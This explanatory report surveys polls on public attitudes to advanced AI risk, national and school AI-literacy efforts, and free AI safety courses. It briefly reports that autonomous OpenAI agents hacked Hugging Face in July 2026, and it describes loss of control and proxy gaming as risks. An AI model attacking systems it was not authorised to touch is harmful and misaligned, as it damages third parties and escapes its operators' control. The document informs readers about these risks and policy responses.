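# Public and policymaker understanding of advanced AI risk, and international bodies that assess it

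## Background: who has to judge AI risk, and what they know now

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), also called "frontier AI", means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems, which write text and computer code, analyse data and answer questions in most fields. More and more of them work as AI agents. A person sets a goal, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

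Most of the people who must decide what to do about advanced AI have never built or tested it. Voters choose between candidates who disagree about it. Legislators write rules for it, or decide not to, and ministers decide how much to spend on testing and which agreements to sign with other governments. They all need to know roughly what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would help, and they mostly have to rely on what others tell them.

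### The risks at issue

Public argument about AI risk often treats several different worries as one. One is misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm and the system does what that person wants. For instance, it might write malicious software, run a fraud on thousands of people at once or help with a biological weapon. Another is accidents, where nobody wants the harm, as when a medical tool recommends the wrong dose or a coding agent deletes a company's records.

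Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It differs from an ordinary accident because the system keeps working, perhaps very competently, towards something its operators did not intend, and is difficult to correct. The worst outcome people fear is human extinction.

AI could cause widespread social harm even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Its use by large numbers of people could lead to job losses, raise electricity prices near data centres and concentrate power in a few firms.

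Some real incidents fall under more than one heading. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes the incident as one of a spate of security breaches. People cite it when they talk about loss of control because autonomous agents carried out the attack. But it also bears on misuse, because the same skills would be just as useful to a human attacker.

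### Why most people depend on experts

Hardly anyone who drives over a bridge could check the engineer's calculations. Relying on experts is common and usually works, because bridges have a long track record and inspectors with no stake in the construction firm examine them.

This dependence is more awkward with advanced AI. A system acquires its behaviour by training on enormous quantities of data, rather than from developers writing it line by line. The trained system is a vast collection of numbers that even its developers cannot read as a list of rules. Somebody has to test it to learn what it can do, and the result holds for the version tested, under the conditions of the test. A new version may follow within weeks. Systems that do not exist yet cannot be tested, so their capabilities can only be forecast.

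The experts with the closest view of the newest AI systems work for the companies that sell them. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey from September 2026, found that 74% of US adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot.

A layperson who cannot check an argument can still assess the person making it by asking whether their earlier predictions came true, who pays them, and whether specialists with different employers agree. For advanced AI, the answers do not yet help much, because records of prediction are short, much of the expertise is inside the industry, and specialists disagree widely.

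### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to make decisions about AI before such disagreements are settled. A government that acts now has only weak evidence, and may impose a costly rule that turns out to be useless or aimed at the wrong danger. If it waits for strong evidence, it may get that evidence from the harm it wanted to prevent. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by a large international group of experts, introduced the term "evidence dilemma" for this problem.

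In the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, the US federal government had to choose between binding rules for AI companies and something looser. On September 29, President Donald Trump announced an agreement with industry leaders. Instead of new federal rules, the companies accepted voluntary measures, including third-party safety tests of their models and tighter internal controls. Claims Journal also reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had by then promised to slow the development of the most advanced models and called for stricter safeguards.

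Before making that choice, an official would have liked to know how often agents behave this way outside a few publicised cases, whether third-party tests catch the behaviour before release, how much a slowdown would cost, and whether Chinese developers would use the time to catch up. Answering any one of these questions properly takes many months, and companies keep releasing models in the meantime. Putting off the choice would have left the July arrangements in force, so it would not have been neutral.

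Many Americans want both caution and a lead over China. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Yet 69% thought it important for the United States to stay ahead of China.

Better science can shorten the wait and show which early measures would be easy to reverse if they proved mistaken, but it does not resolve the dilemma.

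### Assessment, evaluation and regulation

Three activities that often share the word "oversight" do different jobs.

An evaluation is a direct test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give a model a copy of a bank's network and see whether it can break in. A scientific assessment is a structured expert review of existing research, written to inform decisions without prescribing them. Its writers would gather all such tests, judge the quality of each, and state what the evidence as a whole supports and how confident they are. Regulation is a set of binding rules that a public authority enforces, such as a law against releasing any model that scores above a certain threshold on the bank test.

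In everyday use, these terms are less distinct. The "third-party safety assessments" in the White House agreement are evaluations as defined here, because they test particular models. The agreement is not regulation, because the companies joined it voluntarily.

The distinction helps identify the cause when something fails. Legislatures may fail to act on an excellent assessment, or they may pass a strict law based on one unrepresentative test.

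The standard criteria for judging an assessment come from research on environmental and development policy. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) examined why some scientific information influences what people do while much of it goes unused. It concluded that information is more likely to be effective when it is credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. Information is credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. It is relevant, or "salient" in the paper's terms, if it answers a question that the decision-maker has. It is legitimate if those affected see the process that produced it as unbiased, respectful of their differing values and fair to opposing views.

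Each quality can be present without the others. An AI company's own security team might write an excellent report on AI-assisted hacking that is certainly relevant and may be credible, but a foreign ministry that had no part in it has good reason to hesitate before relying on it. A university group might spend three years on a rigorous and open review and end up describing models that nobody uses any more. A committee with one appointee from every country could answer promptly and be accepted by governments as fair, while scientists wonder whether the appointees know the subject.

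Cash and colleagues also found that raising one quality can lower another. Involving more governments in drafting may make a report more legitimate but also slower, vaguer or, to researchers, politically tainted. The three qualities also depend partly on the audience, since a process that looks fair in Washington may look like an American project elsewhere. Their remedy was sustained work at the boundary between experts and decision-makers: regular two-way communication, translation between technical and political language, and mediation where interests conflict.

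### What the public thinks

The people for whom all this is meant already have opinions, and pollsters have measured them often, above all in the United States.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Asked about the pace of AI development in the US, 64% said it was too fast and 8% said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) put the share satisfied with the pace at 27%. Majorities in both parties said AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view.

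Two polls suggest that people who are unsure about the pace of AI would mostly call it about right if they had to choose, rather than pick the more prudent-sounding answer, "too quickly." Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey that offered "not sure" as an answer. Although 16% chose it, 63% still said too quickly, almost exactly the AP-NORC figure, and only 19% said about right. The polls were seven months apart, however, so a change in mood could have hidden an effect of the wording.

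Answers to questions about catastrophe depend far more on wording. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults by telephone from September 24 to 27, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which together make up the headline figure of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

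Someone can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they give one chance in a thousand, so the 73% figure doesn't show how many people think it likely. The word "potentially" also makes it easier to express concern. The share drops when pollsters ask about likelihood. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely. Different populations and the summer's news may explain part of the gap between 73% and 27%, but most of it surely comes from the difference between being concerned about something and thinking it likely.

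In the same poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of the sample thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it. Of those who thought extinction likely, fewer than one in ten named AI. Jain's title attributes this to indifference. These voters may just as well believe that no politician would act on the risk. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. Or the answer "likely" may have been a passing reaction to a frightening question rather than a firm belief.

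Even in a poll taken two months after the Hugging Face hack, more Americans feared misuse of AI than loss of control. Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

The best single source on how Americans feel about AI in general is Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data on November 16. It compares five surveys from 2026 that asked different questions, by Pew, Gallup with Bentley University, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. Their samples ranged from 1,320 to 3,488 adults. All five used probability samples, meaning that the pollster picks people at random instead of letting them volunteer. Roser insisted on this because opt-in polls can mislead. One found that 20%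 of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3%.

In every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the answers offered. Pew's June survey offered a middle position, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, with slightly different wording, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one. Quinnipiac's March question had no middle position, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Strong opinions were also mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

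Attitudes to AI vary between countries. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported Gallup surveys in 37 countries in which optimism outweighed concern overall, though worry ran high in Western countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37. An international body that writes about AI risk is therefore addressing some publics that are already worried and many that are not, and a tone that reassures one may seem alarmist to another.

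### How far specialists agree

If the experts agreed, the public's mood would matter less, because a minister could simply follow the experts. They do not.

An Anthropic study, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), put largely the same questions to US adults and to the company's own staff. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers thought the same about their own work. A Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, surveyed in August.

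The two groups held similar views of what AI could already do, according to the Korean summary. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore disagree mainly about how quickly the technology will improve and how much time it will save, and much less about how an economy responds. When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff.

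The 91% figure cannot settle the matter for legislators or anyone else outside Anthropic. The company's employees use the newest systems all day, and many of them can see what is coming next, which is a reason to trust their judgment. But they also chose to join a company founded on the expectation of powerful AI, and many presumably own a share of it, which is a reason to suspect bias.

Even Anthropic's staff were divided, with more than half expecting AI to be able to take over most of their work by 2030. Sacher and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts vary widely and are fiercely debated. They also say it is unclear how soon AI models might be able to build their own successors, which could speed up progress further. A government that expected this within a few years would build quite different institutions from one that thought it remote.

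### Worried is not the same as informed

All these surveys measure attitudes and expectations. Pollsters have looked far less into how much respondents know about AI.

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people how much they felt they knew about AI. Fourteen percent said a great deal, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. The answers had been nearly identical eleven months earlier, although use of AI had grown in between. Self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know, since it takes some knowledge to notice what one is missing.

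Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, came closer to testing what people know. Their October 2025 web survey asked 2,519 US adults whether they agreed with statements about "hallucination", the tendency of AI systems to make things up. Seventy-four percent agreed that an AI's answer may be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 66% that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question. Fewer people answered correctly when the statement was false and they had to reject it. Just 51% disagreed that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, while 18% agreed and the rest took neither side. Just 49% rejected the claim that AI makes things up only when someone uses it badly. People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, so the lower figures are probably the better estimate of what they know.

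About 42% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", a belief that bears directly on loss of control. A third disagreed. The statement is vague enough to defend, since a person does start every system running, but anyone who takes it literally will find a story like the Hugging Face hack hard to understand, or will look for the human who gave the order.

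In Eom and colleagues' survey, 48% of people with no more than a high-school education rated AI's risk to society in the top two points of a five-point scale, as did 48% of those with a four-year degree. Support for industry funding of AI research did differ, rising from 39% in the first group to 61% in the second. Schooling is a crude proxy for knowledge of AI, but there is no sign in these numbers that worry simply comes from a lack of education, or that educated people have reasoned their way out of it. Well-informed people can worry too; Amodei, who runs one of the leading developers, promised to slow down.

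A knowledge test suited to these decisions would cover much more than chatbot mistakes. It would include whether developers can predict what a system will do from its inner workings, what passing a safety test does and does not rule out, and which tests the law currently requires. Voters who knew these things might worry more about some risks and less about others, and experiments on how information changes people's views have begun to measure such shifts.

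The surveys don't show what legislators understand, because they sampled only ordinary adults, registered voters or one company's employees. A few hundred people in each capital will vote on AI laws, and the evidence of what they understand comes mainly from their questions at hearings, which their staff often write.

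## General AI education in schools and national online courses

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to understand, use and judge AI systems. Governments have tried to raise it across whole populations, with free online courses for adults, guidance for schools and, in the European Union, a legal duty on employers. The designers of these efforts mostly wanted people to notice AI in daily life, use it sensibly and feel less intimidated by it, and hardly any of the work began from a concern about advanced AI. Some of the teaching would still help a voter judge the larger risks, though some may make them harder to judge.

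### Elements of AI

The best-known national course is Finland's Elements of AI, which the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in May 2018, aiming to teach the basics to 1% of Finns, or about 54,000 people. Within four months nearly 90,000 people from 80 countries had enrolled, the University of Helsinki reported, and over 200 organisations had pledged to train their staff in AI. In December 2019, at the end of its presidency of the EU Council, Finland offered the course free to all EU citizens, with funding from its economics ministry, according to Digital Watch's *Finland offers AI course for free to EU citizens*. The new target was 1% of EU citizens. By April 2021 the course was running in 22 EU countries, according to the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries*.

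Students need no programming and very little mathematics. The six chapters cover the definition of AI, problem solving, probability, machine learning, neural networks and the effects of AI on society. In one exercise, students use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to work out whether a message is spam. The course takes about 30 hours. KAMK, a Finnish university of applied sciences, gives two credits for it. KAMK's *Elements of AI (2cr)* listing says students will be able to evaluate news and discussions about AI critically.

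By July 2026, the online course Elements of AI had passed 2 million registrations from more than 170 countries, according to Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI*. About 40% of participants are women and a quarter are over 45, so the course has reached well beyond the young men who usually sign up for technology courses.

But these are counts of people who signed up, and the organisers' announcements give no figure for those who finished. A free 30-hour course that students can quit without penalty probably loses a large share of them. Finland's European target, one per cent of EU citizens, is about 4.5 million people, so even the worldwide registrations are less than half of it. There also seems to be no published study that tested students before and after the course to measure how much they learned.

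In the original version of the course, the final chapter dismissed takeover by a superintelligent machine as a film plot. It argued that AI methods are automated reasoning built on understandable principles, and that stories about killer robots distract from real problems. It then covered biased algorithms, faked images, privacy and jobs. This view of takeover was common in 2018, when no AI system could hold a long conversation or break into a company's computer systems. It also suited the founders' aim, which the University of Helsinki and MinnaLearn, the company that now runs Reaktor's side of the project, describe as helping people to be "empowered, not threatened" by AI. Someone who took the course then would have learned a still-accurate explanation of how neural networks train, but also a confident dismissal of loss of control that many specialists now reject.

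### A framework for schools

On June 18, 2026, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a shared description of what pupils should know about AI. It is not binding, and ministries, schools and textbook writers can use the parts that suit them.

It contains 19 competences in four domains. Seven come under "Engage with AI", which covers recognising AI, checking its output and understanding its biases and energy use. The other three domains have four each. "Create with AI" covers creative work, "Manage AI" covers dividing tasks between people and machines, and "Shape AI" covers designing and testing AI systems. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with a classroom task for each. Many of the tasks need no computer.

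The last competence under "Manage AI" is to monitor and evaluate the use of AI while solving a problem. At the basic level, pupils look at examples from sport, journalism and music and decide where a person should play a more active part. At the intermediate level, they watch short videos of self-driving cars in different traffic situations, compare what the car does with what a human driver might have done, and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. At the advanced level, teams use AI tools to make a public awareness campaign, perhaps about food waste. They stop at checkpoints to compare the material with their goals, and change who does what if the material is misleading or off target.

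A good teacher could use the car lesson's question of when a person should take over to make pupils think about how quickly someone would notice a mistake, and whether a passenger who has been reading for an hour could react in time. But the discussion assumes that the override works. In a loss of control, it doesn't work, or nobody realises in time that they should use it. None of the 19 competences covers loss of control, and none covers AI-assisted hacking or weapons.

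The background knowledge in the framework comes closer. The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), states that explaining how an algorithm reaches its results can be difficult or even impossible, and that people should understand, check and regulate AI systems. Its glossary has entries for AI agents and for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI with the versatility of a well-educated adult, adding that no such systems currently exist. The reference list includes the first International AI Safety Report. None of the framework's classroom tasks is built around this material.

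One lesson, which teaches pupils to correct phrases such as "AI thinks" or "AI understands" because AI has no human understanding or intentions, could even mislead them. The lesson has a good reason behind it, since the framework cites a survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion and some had preferred it to a person for a serious conversation. But a pupil could easily conclude that a system without intentions cannot work towards something its operators don't want. A chess program has no wishes in the human sense, but it still works to beat its opponent. Eom and colleagues found that many Americans already agree that AI can only do what humans tell it to do, and careless teaching of this lesson might add to their number.

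More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the 2025 draft, according to *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026), a post announcing the final version. Some found the draft too positive about AI. The revision put more weight on reflection and well-being, and on the idea that declining to use AI can be a responsible choice. All of this concerns a pupil's own use of AI, with little about whether society should build a given system at all.

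Teachers' inexperience with AI may be a bigger obstacle than course content. In 2024, only about 40% of teachers in OECD school systems had received any training on AI, and one in three used AI.

### PISA 2029

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, will provide the first international measurement of how much of this material pupils have learned. Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029* explains that the test has included an "innovative domain" alongside reading, mathematics and science since 2012. In 2029, that domain will be media and AI literacy. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) will run the 2029 round in more than 90 countries and economies.

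*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the test's design, defines five competences: acting ethically and responsibly, finding and using information, analysing and evaluating it, collaborating, and creating. In a sample task on a simulated computer, a pupil receives a chat message with instructions to analyse a news story on a website. The pupil searches for keywords in a new tab, opens several other sites and sends back an answer. The test will also simulate generative AI tools, according to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students' Media and AI Literacy*.

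This is a much better design than a questionnaire, because it records what pupils do when a claim looks doubtful. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues justify the test by citing dangers that young people face online, namely misinformation, wrong or inappropriate answers from AI, cyberbullying, identity theft, loss of privacy and grooming. They do not include loss of control of AI among these dangers. One of the draft's "big ideas" is that a technology industry with economic and political interests shapes how AI systems are developed, which is relevant to the governance of advanced AI. A pupil who has absorbed this idea will read a company's account of its own safety more carefully.

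Most of the pupils who take the test in 2029 will not be able to vote until about 2032, but most of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to take over the bulk of their work by 2030.

### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The EU tried to use the law to educate working adults about AI. Article 4 of its AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. It bound "providers", which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", which use them professionally. The duty applied regardless of size or sector, so it covered a dental practice with a chatbot as well as a large AI developer.

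The original text, as reprinted by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, required both to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated the systems on their behalf, such as contractors. The level required depended on those people's training and experience, the setting, and whom the system affected.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, weakened this. The old wording aimed at a result, but organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and created an extra burden, especially for smaller firms. The amendments also require the Commission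 and national governments to help organisations comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The preamble suggests the new school framework as one source of guidance. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a German learning platform, welcomed the outcome because legislators had kept the duty instead of deleting it.

The remaining duty is light, since companies must do something about AI literacy but can choose what. German companies need no standard course, certificate or AI officer, according to *AI literacy*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator. The guide recommends that they keep records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care if someone comes to harm. Sellers of training sometimes make the law sound stricter. A page advertising Elements of AI in Ireland described AI training as mandatory for all staff who use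 tools such as ChatGPT.

The Act defines AI literacy to include awareness of AI's risks and the harm it can cause, both for people affected by AI and for those who build and use it. But the duty in Article 4 covers only people who work with the systems. A bank that teaches its staff the weaknesses of its loan-scoring software probably complies, even if they have heard nothing about advanced AI. The duty does not extend to the bank's customers.

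There is also little sign that the training works. According to the think tank interface, no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires.

### Measuring AI literacy

That kind of evidence is scarce partly because researchers have mostly measured AI literacy by asking people to rate their own. According to *GLAT* (2024), a 2024 systematic review by Lintner found 13 instruments based on self-reports and only three based on performance. A typical self-report scale has a dozen statements about awareness, use, evaluation and ethics, and people say how well each describes them. By contrast, a knowledge test described in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) has 20 multiple-choice questions, with right answers, on general AI concepts, logic systems and machine learning.

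Self-reports measure what people believe about their skill, which, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, is different from the skill itself. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) pooled studies that had used both self-reports and direct measures of skill, and found only limited agreement between them. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch. Any one person may be overconfident, underconfident or about right.

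Self-ratings can mislead when they are used to judge whether a course works. If participants rate their understanding at 4 out of 10 before a course and 7 afterwards, they may have learned a lot, or they may just feel less intimidated, which has some value but won't help them spot a bad argument. Ratings can also fall after a good course because students have discovered how much they didn't know. *Beyond AI Literacy* supports using self-reports to measure confidence itself, for instance to find out which teachers feel unprepared, but warns against treating them as proof of proficiency.

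Tests of practical skill lag furthest behind for AI agents. A recent review cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* found no validated test of the full set of skills a person needs to control an agent, including limiting what it may do, recovering from its errors and checking its work independently. These are the everyday skills most closely related to the problem of loss of control.

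### Durable basics or current decisions

The school framework focuses on knowledge and skills chosen to stay relevant as AI develops. There is a strong case for this. A curriculum takes years to write, approve and bring into classrooms, so a lesson about this year's most capable system would be out of date before it reached a textbook. Basic principles last longer, and what Elements of AI taught about neural networks in 2018 still helps explain why developers cannot work out a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Specialists also disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe, so teachers have good reason not to tell twelve-year-olds which forecast to believe.

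One objection to relying on general AI education in schools is that adults are making the decisions now. Knowing that chatbots make things up is useful, but it does not help anyone judge whether voluntary third-party testing is an adequate substitute for law. Interface similarly argues that general knowledge is not enough for staff who operate consequential systems in the workplace. Some "basics" also become outdated sooner than expected, as the 2018 dismissal of superintelligence did.

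The second argument seems stronger for adults. For schools, it is mainly a reason to choose the basics differently, because some facts about advanced AI risk are as durable as anything in the framework. Safety tests have limits and a system could competently pursue an unintended goal, whichever models are in use this year. Schools could teach this without adding a new subject. Under the framework, pupils already design criteria for evaluating an AI system and compare its performance across different inputs and users, so a teacher could also ask them what the system might do that their test would miss. The class that watched the self-driving cars could go on to discuss what happens if the car no longer responds to the driver.

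School curricula will always change too slowly to cover which safety tests the law requires this year or what the latest incident showed, so adults who want to know have to turn to specialised courses.

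## Courses about the risks of advanced AI

Three organizations offer adults free courses on the risks of advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, has one. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people for jobs in AI safety, runs several. AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a small advocacy group, has one that covers Canadian policy.

### The Center for AI Safety's textbook course

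"AI Safety, Ethics and Society" is the closest of the three to a university course. It takes twelve weeks at about five hours a week and assumes no technical knowledge, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*. In each of the first eight weeks, participants spend two to four hours on readings, lectures and short assignments, then join a 90-minute video call with a small group and a facilitator. They spend the last four weeks on a project of their own.

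The first week covers deep learning (the method behind current AI systems) and scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data. People who already know this material can ask to skip the week. The other topics come from the textbook by the center's director, Hendrycks (2024), *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. They include malicious use, accidents, rogue AI, competition between developers, governance, and technical weaknesses such as proxy gaming, where a system scores well on the measure its trainers chose without doing what they wanted.

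Much of the material comes from older fields, including safety engineering, the study of complex systems, and game theory. This suits officials, because someone who has regulated chemical plants or banks already knows a good deal about how organisations let accidents happen and can apply that knowledge to AI.

The center's course pages give no figures for enrolment, completion or funding. The most recent cohort with published dates finished on February 1, 2026. The center has looked for students well outside computer science. For example, *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025) invited political scientists to apply.

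Participants earn a certificate by attending the first phase and handing in a project, with no exam to test what they learned. The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* lists prize-winning work from 2025, including a method for detecting hijacked AI agents and a study of how far China might centralise its computing power by 2030. Because these projects show the best students' work, they are not evidence of what the average student can do.

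### BlueDot Impact's courses

BlueDot started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants, and by 2026 the organization had trained over 10,000 people, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. That total includes people who took its biosecurity courses.

Most people begin with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that they can take in five days or five weeks. Each of its five units consists of three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video call with about eight others and a facilitator. Participants can then specialise. For example, *Frontier AI Governance*, also from BlueDot Impact, is a 40-hour course for people from fields such as law, diplomacy and engineering who want to work on policy.

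In April 2026, BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of applicants to its AGI course and about three-quarters of applicants to its governance course. It looked for people who were already applying for jobs in the field, building things or writing, and who would act on the course within six months. A civil servant who only wanted to do their current job better might well have been turned down. Anyone can read the AGI course materials online.

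BlueDot has been much more open about its results than the other two providers. Its most detailed figures are from a 2024 course on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In the March round, 74% of participants attended the last taught session and 36% submitted a project, as Jones (2024) reported in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. In the next round, these figures were 67% and 50%, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro*.

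Jones compares this with completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses. The comparison overstates BlueDot's success, because anyone can easily sign up for most online courses, while BlueDot selects its participants and puts them in small groups where someone notices if they are missing. Still, keeping two-thirds of a class of working adults for eight sessions is impressive.

There is less evidence about learning. In the June 2024 round, participants did comprehension exercises and marked their own answers. Staff also read the projects, talked to facilitators and interviewed participants, most of whom could recall the gist of the main techniques. But BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews* notes that people who had dropped out did not reply to interview requests. BlueDot also reported no pre-course test, so it is hard to tell how much of this knowledge was new.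 Participants rated the core readings 4.35 out of 5 on average, which measures satisfaction rather than learning.

In November 2026 BlueDot Impact advertised that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It did not define an impactful role on the same page, or compare graduates with similar people who had not taken a course. Since BlueDot prefers applicants who are already trying to enter the field, some of these graduates would have found such jobs anyway. BlueDot could better estimate the effect of its courses by also tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected.

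The courses are free because donors pay for them. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about $5 million (*BlueDot Impact General Support (2024)*, 2024). According to Good Ventures, it later recommended another $25.6 million over three years.

### How the Canadian course aged

AIGS Canada's course is for people early in a policy career or new to AI policy. It assumes they know the basics of AI risk, and AIGS Canada recommends taking a BlueDot governance course first. Students work alone through six units of readings and questions. They start with Canada's position as a "middle power", a country with influence but no leading AI company of its own. They then cover ways of influencing policy, the main Canadian organisations and how Parliament makes law, technical governance, Canada's measures so far, and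 proposals for the future. AIGS Canada's *Canadian AI Policy Course* describes an earlier version with facilitators, for which the organisers chose applicants who seemed most likely to do original policy work afterwards.

Individual Canadian donors fund AIGS Canada, according to its *Who we are* page. The course site gives no enrolment or completion figures. As evidence, it profiles five former participants, one of whom manages the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In the *AIGS Canadian AI Policy Course Feedback Form*, students rate how likely they are to recommend the course and, on a scale of one to five, how much more confident they feel. The form has no option for reporting a fall in confidence and no question that tests knowledge.

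According to a notice at the top of the course, AIGS Canada last updated it in October 2025, lacks the capacity to keep it current, and is looking for a volunteer to take over. Some of the small team that built the course have jobs at other organisations. In October 2025, according to AIGS Canada's *News*, the group also published a white paper warning that the Canadian government might have less than 18 months to act.

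The unit on lawmaking uses the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a failed federal bill, as its main example (AIGS Canada, *The Canadian AI Ecosystem*). The national AI strategy that the government published in June 2026 does not revive AIDA (BLG, *Canada's new AI for All strategy*, 2026). The government has since turned to narrower bills. Bill C-34 would put duties on some chatbot services, including rules on harmful content and crisis intervention (Fasken, *Canada's National AI Strategy*, 2026), and Bill C-36 would regulate automated decision-making (AI Governance Tracker, *Timeline*). The course covers neither bill.

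The international unit is just as out of date. One reading in AIGS Canada's *Canada's Role in Global AI Governance* covers how Canada could use its 2025 G7 presidency. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI risk at the June 2026 G7 meeting in France, while some Canadian experts wanted the middle powers to form their own. Canada had also joined Germany in a new Sovereign Technology Alliance, which CIGI's *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* describes as the most promising geopolitical idea in Canada's AI strategy.

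The parts specific to AI are out of date, but the parts about how Canadian government works are still almost entirely accurate. Bills still pass through Parliament in the same way, the provinces still run health care and education, and officials still settle much of the detail of a law in regulations after it has passed. A newcomer to policy would learn a lot from these readings, but could get most of it from any good introduction to Canadian government.

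### Choosing a curriculum

Paid staff can keep a course much more current. In April 2026, the unit on harm in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course offered a choice of four threats: concentration of power, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles), pandemics, and the collapse of critical infrastructure. By September, BlueDot Impact had reorganised the unit around loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and had added an exercise on the July hack of Hugging Face to the opening unit.

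Constantly rewriting a course makes it hard to tell whether it works, because spring and autumn participants study different material. A dramatic recent incident can also take up more of the discussion than it deserves. The Center for AI Safety has a printed textbook from 2024 and an abridged, updated version on the online course platform Coursera. For most providers, the sensible compromise is probably a stable core plus one short unit on current events, with someone paid to replace that unit.

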